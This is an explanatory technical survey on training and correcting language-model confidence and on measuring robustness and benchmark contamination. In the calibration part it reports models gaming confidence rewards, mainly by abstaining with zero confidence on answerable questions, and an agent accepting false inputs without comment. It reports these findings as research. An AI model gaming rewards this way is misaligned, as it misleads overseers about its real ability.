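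Tan and colleagues also proved that one can build such rewards from the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. With a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if its confidence is above *t*. Suppose the tester draws *t* at random, with density 2(1 − *t*), and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence *q* exceeds *t*. A right answer then earns 2*q* − *q*² on average and a wrong one earns −*q*². This is the reward that Damani and colleagues used, so training with it is equivalent to training on the whole range of penalties at once.

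Tan and colleagues trained small models with several rewards and omitted the algorithm's division by the standard deviation. With only the Brier or logarithmic score as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B got almost nothing right, as the theory predicts. On hard questions with missing documents, its accuracy was 21% with a reward for correctness alone, 20% with the Brier score subtracted, 10% with twice the Brier score subtracted and 2% with the logarithmic score added. The last two rewards also reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems, but did much less damage on another set and on document questions with nothing missing, so models do not always game a reward that can be gamed.

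Some of the gaming amounted to abstaining, because the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, but it did this on many questions it could have learned to answer. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. A model trained with a reward that met all the conditions solved only 33% of the easier problems in a maths set, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone.

### Confidence values the model rarely tries

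Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model samples, which limits how much any of these rewards can teach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses before such training began, even though many of their answers were wrong. If a model states the value *c* with probability π, the push that training gives to *c* is

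π × (average reward for stating *c* − average reward overall).

Training only very weakly reinforces a confidence value that the model states once in a thousand responses, even if that value would receive a much higher reward than the one the model usually states.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its discrimination did not improve. The model's confidence mostly moved between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Damani and colleagues saw discrimination improve with the same reward on a different model, so the problem may depend on the model's state before RLCR training.

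The proposed remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The developer samples 50 responses to each question and labels each response with a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the responses are right, the right ones get 0.7 and the wrong ones get 0.2. The training set includes every confidence value equally often, and the model learns reasoning only from the right responses. This improved calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, with little change in accuracy.

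### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

RLCR usually lowers accuracy somewhat compared with ordinary RLVR. The drop was under one percentage point in Damani and colleagues' experiments, and 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 points for the three models that Lee and Lee trained on maths. Ma and colleagues argue that such losses come from a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration.

They argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration can push an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let *R* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the model's confidence in it. If the model is overconfident, one way to improve calibration is to make high-confidence responses less probable. But if confidence is at all informative, high-confidence responses are right more often, so this also makes right responses less probable. Mathematically, the inner product of the two goals' gradients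 is a negative number times the covariance of *R* and φ, so it is negative whenever that covariance is positive.

The derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, but an overconfident model can also close the gap between them by getting more answers right. If the gap is squared, this effect is always at least as large as the one behind the conflict. The result also concerns single training steps, whereas Damani and colleagues' formula shows that the best final policy is both accurate and calibrated. The conflict can therefore slow or misdirect training, but it doesn't force a developer to choose between accuracy and calibration.

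Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), separates them. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards. The reward for correctness affects only the tokens of the first part. The reward for confidence affects only the tokens of the second, and is larger the closer the stated figure is to a target that mixes the response's own result with the average result of the eight responses in its group. On five sets of maths problems, Qwen3-8B had these results with stated confidence:

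| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO roughly preserved the accuracy of the GRPO model, which got 60.4% right in the runs where the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities instead of asking for it.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the target instead of the squared difference. Suppose that 70% of a large group of responses are right, that the model can't tell which, and that the target gives equal weight to the group's accuracy and the individual result. The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The model minimizes its average distance from the target by stating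 a confidence of 0.85, even though only 70% of the responses are right.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, keeps DCPO's separation but does not have the model write a number. They added two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and defined confidence as

*c* = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

This can take any value between 0 and 1, and the training algorithm can adjust it directly to reduce its squared distance from the target, without waiting for the model to sample a better figure. CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers, by giving more weight to responses whose result was a surprise, such as a confident mistake. These are the results on maths problems for three sizes of Qwen3, with accuracy first and ECE second:

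| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 46.0%, 0.391 | 66.0%, 0.221 | 71.7%, 0.174 |
| RLCR | 49.4%, 0.145 | 66.3%, 0.186 | 68.2%, 0.167 |
| DCPO | 50.1%, 0.203 | 65.1%, 0.220 | 71.5%, 0.222 |
| CREDO | 51.4%, 0.115 | 68.9%, 0.116 | 75.3%, 0.094 |

CREDO had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE at every size, so accuracy and calibration can improve together. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' advice to separate the two goals, because CREDO does so. But Fan and colleagues' runs cast doubt on the size of DCPO's benefit. DCPO was no better calibrated than GRPO on the 8B model, and RLCR, which does not separate the goals, reduced accuracy only at that size. However, each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and results varied across repeated runs. Over three runs of the 8B model, average ECE was 0.217 for DCPO and 0.199 for GRPO, a difference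 too small to show which is better calibrated.

Fan and colleagues also tested a simpler design. They trained the 8B model for correctness alone and trained a small added component to predict whether each answer was right. This design reached 70.2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.106 and a discrimination score of 0.902, compared with 0.933 for CREDO. Most of the gain in calibration was therefore possible without changing how the model learned to answer.

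### Correcting confidence after training

A developer can also correct a model's confidence figures without changing the model. For multiple-choice questions, the standard method is temperature scaling, which divides the options' raw scores by a temperature τ before applying softmax, as in sampling. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers and chooses the single τ that minimises the average of −ln(probability of the right option). For an overconfident model, τ is above 1. With two options and τ = 3, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.79, and one of 0.90 becomes 0.68.

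Platt scaling works on any single score *s*, such as a stated percentage or the share of samples that agree. The corrected confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*as* + *b*))),

and the developer fits *a* and *b* to a set of answers marked right or wrong. The fit makes the average corrected confidence on those answers equal to their accuracy, so it is only as precise as the accuracy estimate. Going from 250 marked answers to 1,000 halves the margin of error, from about five percentage points to two and a half. With so few numbers to fit, several hundred marked answers are generally enough for one kind of question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, warn that a temperature fitted to one dataset often does not suit another.

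Platt scaling can't improve discrimination. As long as the slope *a* is positive, a higher score becomes a higher confidence, so the answers stay in the same order and AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. Temperature scaling never changes which option the model ranks highest. With more than two options, it can slightly reorder answers to different questions, because the top option's probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others. But it uses no new evidence about which answers are wrong.

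This matters most for models that are uniformly confident. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model stated about 100% confidence in every answer, so Platt scaling could at best replace every figure with 63%, which would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a user find the mistakes. To do better, a correction must use more information than the score. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to read each question and response and predict whether the answer was right. It had an ECE of 0.07 and a discrimination score of 0.66, almost as good as RLCR, but a user would have to run two large models. Ma and colleagues tried a much smaller classifier that used only statistics of the token probabilities, and it did poorly, with an ECE of 0.271 and a discrimination score of 0.575.

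When labeled answers are scarce, a base model can be used instead to correct a post-trained model's confidence, because base models tend to be better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the base model Gemma-3-12B to correct the confidence of the much larger GPT-4o, reducing its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the same method reduced the ECE on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4%.

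## How is robustness to distribution shift measured?

Testers usually measure robustness by running a system on ordinary test questions and on altered versions of the same questions, then comparing the scores. Because each altered question is paired with its original, the difference in scores can't come from one set covering harder topics. Testers can also compare two separate sets, such as old and new exam papers, but then they have to show that the sets are equally hard.

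### Reporting the drop

Call the score on the original questions *C* and the score on the altered ones *P*. The absolute drop is *C* − *P*, and the relative drop is

100(*C* − *P*)/*C*.

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on how the drop in accuracy is measured. Suppose altering the test questions lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 72% and model B's from 40% to 28%. B looks more robust in percentage points, losing 12 to A's 18, but A looks more robust in relative terms, losing 20% of its score to B's 30%. A's errors nearly triple, from 10% to 28%, while B's rise by a fifth. If the questions have four options, guessing would score 25%, so B has lost 12 of the 15 points it had above chance. A report should therefore give each model's accuracy on both the original and the altered questions, so that readers can make the comparison that suits their purpose and see that A is far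 more accurate than B on the altered questions.

An average can hide a group of inputs on which the system fails. If A's 72% is the average of 90% on questions with typos, 84% on reworded questions and 42% on questions in an unfamiliar dialect, its worst-group score is 42%, which is the relevant figure for people who write in that dialect. A reliable worst-group score requires enough questions in every group, because the lowest score among many small groups will often be low by chance.

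People who use a benchmark to choose a model also need to know whether the alterations change the models' ranking. A common measure is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the ranking stays the same and −1 if it reverses.

All these figures depend on how strongly the tester alters the questions. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered 100 grade-school maths problems at up to five levels of severity. Each model's collapse point was the lowest level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its original value. By that standard, model B has collapsed, while model A has narrowly avoided it. All four models Golsefid tested collapsed when the problem came with conflicting instructions, though the stronger ones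 handled rewording and format changes well.

### Unknown training data

A tester can call an input unfamiliar only if they know what the training data contained. This is possible with a small model built for the purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a collection of simple stories expected to contain no spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to a model trained only on them. Commercial models are trained on much of the web, and their developers rarely publish the data. As Zhao points out, such a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data.

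Test questions that leaked into the training data can distort measured robustness in either direction. If the supposedly unfamiliar questions leaked, the model keeps its high score and looks robust. If only the original questions leaked, the original score is too high, and part of the drop occurs because memorised answers don't help on the new questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives direct evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers let four base models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, although the prompt contained none of them. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every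 leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without the leak, so the new ranking doesn't show that it is the worst of the four at new problems.

Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data would not be enough. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for texts that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these rewordings.

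They also trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half left out of training. It did not rise on a related test, though its scores there were close to chance anyway. A model can therefore do well on questions it never trained on, and appear to have learned a general skill, because it trained on similar questions.

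### Finding unfamiliar questions

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways in which the answers to a test can reach a model, each with its own remedy:

| Type of leak | What reaches the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, even reworded or translated | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The document on which the question is based | Control the sources, or combine several in one question |
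| Temporal | The outcome of an event the question asks about | Ask about events still undecided when training ended |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Change names, numbers and other details |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Isolate the system and review its logs |

A private test set prevents only direct leaks. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, keeps its questions private and publishes a leaderboard and some sample items. Keeping the questions private makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

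Questions newer than a model's training data can't have leaked into it. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their training data ended than on the full set, by at most about 4%. Leaks of older cases could explain this, but so could changes in medicine that the models had not learned. The gap was larger in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), where models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on questions whose outcomes were already known when their training data ended. Claude Opus ranked second on all 208 questions but ninth on the 94 whose outcomes were not yet known, although some of the change in rankings is probably due to chance with so few questions.

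By contrast, *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) found a drop of only about 3.5% between programming questions from before and after June 2024, and some models improved. But many of the models date from 2026, so their training data may well include the newer questions. Splitting questions by date only helps if the date is later than the end of the model's training data. Leaked questions also matter less for choosing between models than for judging one, because inflated scores do not always change the ranking (*Uncheatable Eval*, 2026).

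Rewording a question prevents a model from relying on word-for-word memorisation, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that only new material can detect looser kinds of memorisation. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that 12 models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on medical questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't, and that the gap was 14.5 points without the answer options. Well-known questions may also be easier, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

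Models can become familiar with even a carefully protected test. DeepSWE is a set of software tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the projects concerned. A later test, MaxxBench, makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on DeepSWE and 62.5% on MaxxBench, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models were overfitted to the original tasks, though the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

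Testers can also use other languages, for which there is usually less training text. *KMMMU* (2026), which presents a Korean test, gave three leading models the first 35% of some longer questions and asked them to write the rest. It found no strong evidence of memorisation, but the models usually didn't try to continue the question faithfully, so the check could have missed some memorisation. However, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that performance can fall abruptly when a model meets a different language or specialised jargon, so a low score in Korean may reflect weak Korean rather than a lack of leaked answers.

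### Changes of wording

A robust model should still answer a question correctly after a change that leaves the question's meaning intact. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made such changes to widely used benchmarks, adding typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and irrelevant details, and paraphrasing the questions. People and a language model checked the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

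For each model and type of change, the researchers took the variant that did the most damage and averaged the drop over six multiple-choice tests. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the question | Added details | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
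| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The commercial models were much more robust to stray characters but had little or no advantage with typos. Among the six downloadable models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though this counts even a swap between two neighbours with nearly equal scores. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same, ranged from about 0.63 for the most disruptive changes to about 0.91 for the mildest.

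Romanou and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(*Y*) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

Suppose a model answers ten wordings of each of two questions. It gets one question right every time and the other right five times. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 lies between the questions and 0.125 within them, so wording accounts for two-thirds. In the study, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits where models sampled their answers, because each model answered each wording only once and some answers would have changed even if the wording hadn't.

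Reasoning before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average drop only from 2.8 to 2.4 percentage points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made the drop larger in a newer model, GPT-5.4. With a mistyped letter in 10% of the words, it fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Inserting fillers such as "um" had almost no effect on the four smaller models they tested. The researchers attribute the difference between typos and fillers to tokens, since a misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments, while a filler leaves the other words intact.

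*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared how replacing words with synonyms and rearranging sentences, for instance from active to passive, affected the accuracy of 23 models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, and rearrangement lowered it by 1.64.

Some of the synonyms probably changed more than the style. In the paper's example, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A student who had learned the standard term might hesitate over the new one. The drop also includes the loss of any advantage the models had from memorising the original wording of a famous test.

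The models' ranking on MMLU barely changed, even though their scores fell sharply. With synonyms, Kendall's τ was 0.98, so only two or three of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. It was 0.93 on a reading test and 0.89 on a clinical test, where about 14 pairs swapped. With rearrangement, τ was 0.99 on MMLU and 0.87 on both of the other tests.

Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more on MMLU, but they measured the drop in percentage points. The smallest models scored close to chance or below it, so they had little to lose. Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 points and Qwen3-4B lost 9.7, but those losses were 11% and 15% of their original scores. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less even in percentage points.

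### Altering the information an agent receives

An agent relies on much more than the wording of one question. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, published in October 2026, altered four sources of information:

- the user's request
- the procedures and policies the agent should follow
- the context carried over from earlier work, such as a conversation or a summary
- the descriptions of the tools it can use.

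They altered each of the four sources in three ways, by removing something the agent needed, adding something irrelevant or making something false. For a customer-service agent, this could mean deleting the order number from the request, adding the history of an unrelated order or supplying an outdated refund policy. Each altered task contained only one of the 12 possible combinations of source and alteration. A language model checked that every task still had a solution. When information was missing, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

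Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two sets, once in the original form and once with each of the 12 alterations. APEX-Agents consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon requires agents to use several software applications, and a task counts only if the agent completes it. These are the scores out of 100 before and after the alterations:

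| Model | APEX-Agents | Relative loss | Toolathlon | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 31.7% |
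| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

The percentages in the last row are drops in the average score. Averaging the ten models' individual percentage drops instead gives about the same figure for APEX-Agents but 29.9% for Toolathlon, because the models that scored low on Toolathlon lost a larger share of their scores.

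DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best original score on APEX-Agents but dropped to seventh place. Someone choosing a model from the original scores would have picked it over GPT-5.6-Sol, which lost only 4.9 points. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on that set but the weakest on the original tasks. More capable models tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

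Among the five models with detailed results, changes to procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while information missing from the user's request did by far the most on Toolathlon. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one reduced it by about 5. An agent may get no warning that a description is false, whereas it gets an error message when it calls a missing tool.

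Xu and colleagues then read the logs of 30 attempts, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original. In 27, the agent never mentioned a possible problem. It briefly expressed doubt in two, and in one it clearly stated a problem but gave up without asking the user. It never suggested that someone had altered its information. In 13 cases, it accepted a false value and carried it through to the result. Because the researchers read only failures, the audit doesn't show how often the agent noticed a problem and recovered. The agent might also have failed some of these tasks if it had tried the original version again.

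The Toolathlon sample has only 25 tasks, so each is worth 4 points and Claude Opus 5's drop of 3.7 points is less than one task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop of 41 points on APEX-Agents is much too large for a small sample to explain. The researchers used only the Toolathlon tasks for which they could finish every run within their computing budget, so the 25 are not a random sample of the full 79.

### Differences that nobody recorded

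The inputs a system receives in actual use won't match any tester's list of alterations. If a company has a sample of real inputs without marked answers, it can estimate the system's accuracy on them by reweighting its test results to match the sample's mix of inputs. Suppose 80% of the test messages for a medical chatbot are routine and 20% are complicated, and it answers 90% of the routine ones and 60% of the complicated ones correctly. Its test accuracy is 84%. If 60% of real messages are complicated, the adjusted estimate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%.

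This estimate is correct only if the chatbot is as accurate on each kind of message in use as it was in testing. Suppose doctors wrote half of the complicated test messages and patients wrote the other half, and the chatbot got 80% of the doctors' messages right and 40% of the patients'. If patients write all the complicated messages in actual use, the true accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. The company didn't record who wrote the messages, so its estimate is 12 percentage points too high.

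Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, work out how large this kind of mistake can be. The omitted variable may lie outside the text, like the identity of the writer, or it may be in the text but get lost when software converts the text into numbers. Applied to error rates, their result is

true error rate ≤ adjusted estimate + ρ × *C*_Y × *C*_D × σ × ν.

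The company can compute σ and ν from its data. In the example, σ is 0.35 and measures how badly the recorded variables predict which answers are wrong, while ν is 1.41 and grows with the recorded difference between testing and use. The other three factors depend on the omitted variable. *C*_Y (0.26) measures how much it would help to predict the mistakes, *C*_D (0.95) measures how much it would add to the known difference between testing and use, and ρ (1) measures how closely these two effects go together. The product of all five is 0.12, which equals the error in the estimate.

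A real company would not know ρ, *C*_Y or *C*_D, because they depend on the variable it didn't record. The bound on the error rate would be 33% if it assumed their product was 0.1, and 52% if it assumed 0.5. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out a recorded variable to see how strong such an effect can plausibly be. That gives a reasonable starting point, but the unrecorded variable may have a stronger effect.

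They tested the idea with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and two altered versions of it. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both altered versions, especially the one that changed the logic of the problems rather than only surface details such as the numbers. They chose MATH partly because they expected GPT-4.1 to have trained on it. Whether a question was in the training data is an omitted variable, and outside testers cannot record it for most commercial models.

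Grading a random sample of a few hundred answers from actual use shows how well the model performs there without guesswork, even if the tester overlooked some variables. The company needs to draw a new sample when its users or their questions change.

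## Does calibration survive a change in the inputs?

A model that becomes less accurate on unfamiliar inputs can still be calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of how far confidence falls with accuracy, using classifiers that sorted images and texts into categories or predicted clicks on online adverts. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the inputs differed more from the training data.

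### Distorted images

The researchers applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each at five levels of intensity. They altered the advert data by replacing some of the entries at random. For each test set, the table gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered versions.

| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
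|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Adverts, uncorrected | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Adverts, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
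| Adverts, ten networks | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its advantage shrank as the distortion grew, and on the altered advert data it made calibration worse. The temperature is fitted on ordinary data and does not change afterwards, so a confidence that it correctly lowers to 0.79 in testing will still be 0.79 when blur has reduced accuracy to 60%.

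Averaging the predictions of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point, did best on the images. These networks tend to disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but even that would mean training and running five large language models instead of one.

### A change in how common harm is

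Some shifts are simple enough to correct with arithmetic. Suppose a company tests a classifier that estimates the probability that a message is harmful. Half of the test messages are harmful, and the classifier is calibrated on them. It gives one message a 90% probability of being harmful. In actual use, only one message in 1,000 is harmful.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In this form, Bayes' theorem is

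odds after reading the message = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often such a message occurs among harmful messages than among harmless ones. In the test, the odds of harm were 0.5/0.5 = 1 before reading the message and 0.9/0.1 = 9 after, so the ratio is 9. In actual use, the odds before reading are 0.001/0.999, or 1/999. The odds after reading are therefore 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%.

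About 111 of every 112 messages with this score are harmless. For a message to be 90% likely to be harmful in actual use, its likelihood ratio would have to be 9 × 999 = 8,991, and the classifier would have to give it a probability of 99.99%.

This correction is valid if the classifier was calibrated on the test data, the company knows the new share of harmful messages, and the shift is purely a label shift, meaning that harmful messages look the same in use as in the test, and so do harmless ones.

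The last condition can easily fail, because testers often choose harmless messages that look suspicious, such as news reports about bombings. Suppose 18% of the harmful test messages and 2% of the harmless ones score about 90%, which gives the ratio of 9. If only 0.1% of ordinary harmless messages get that score, the true ratio is 180, and a message with that score is 15% likely to be harmful. The new share of harmful messages is also hard to measure when it is small, since a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten harmful ones.

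One could treat a language model's right and wrong answers as the two categories and apply the same correction. If the model was calibrated on a set of questions where it got 70% right, and it gets 40% right on a new set, the correction would lower a confidence of 80% to 53%. But this assumes that the model is as confident in its wrong answers to the new questions as it was in its wrong answers to the old ones.

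### Confidence that follows consistency

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The five sets of questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Within each set, they kept whole topics out of training, so a model trained on other branches of medicine might have to make these predictions for ophthalmology questions.

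Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the held-out topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read this confidence from an added component instead of asking the models to write a number.

They also compared the trained confidence with the model's consistency, which measures how far it concentrates its probability on one option:

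consistency = 1 − *H*/ln *M*.

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to them. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. If a model assigns 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88, whether or not the 97% option is correct. Its accuracy, as Yax and colleagues define it, is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

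On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly at random, although the model assigned almost no probability to the right option on many questions. On held-out arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

This is probably because the held-out arithmetic was much closer to the training questions than the held-out medical topics were. On medicine and academic subjects, the confidence of arithmetic-trained models followed consistency rather than accuracy. Among individual questions, too, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy.

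On questions like those in its training data, a model can learn from its past results which kinds it usually gets wrong. On other questions, its confidence depends only on its own beliefs. If it learned a falsehood as firmly as it learned most facts, it gives the wrong option a high probability, which can't be used to tell the error from knowledge. Confidence based on consistency therefore stays high. Semantic entropy also misses such errors, and here the problem remained even though the researchers had trained the models on the right answers.

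A shift in the inputs can ruin calibration without changing the model's confidence. Suppose a model is highly consistent on 80 of 100 questions in a familiar subject and gets 76 of those right, so 95% confidence in those answers is well calibrated. In another subject, it is just as consistent on 80 questions but gets only 56 of them right. If the model's confidence follows its consistency, it is still 95% for those answers, but their accuracy is 70%.

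Consistency was worth learning because it correlates with accuracy, and in these experiments it was the part of the training that carried over to new subjects. However, the models were small and answered without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem may notice some mistakes that it would repeat if it answered directly.

### From maths to other subjects

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) tried to make reasoning models' calibration carry over to changed inputs by asking for confidence twice. The models state one probability before they start reasoning and another after they answer. Training rewards the first for matching the share of sampled responses to the question that are right, and the second for accurately predicting whether the particular answer given is right.

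The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems with numerical answers. They tested both models on other maths problems and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). The table uses the confidence the models stated after answering. Accuracy and discrimination are for CALIBER, and the other columns compare its ECE with the ECE from two other training methods. One rewards correctness alone, and the other, RLCR, adds a Brier score to that reward.

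| Model and test | Accuracy | Discrimination | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 78.0% | 0.806 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.585 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.809 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.669 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 |
| 30B, maths | 81.7% | 0.797 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.731 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
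| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.857 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.673 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

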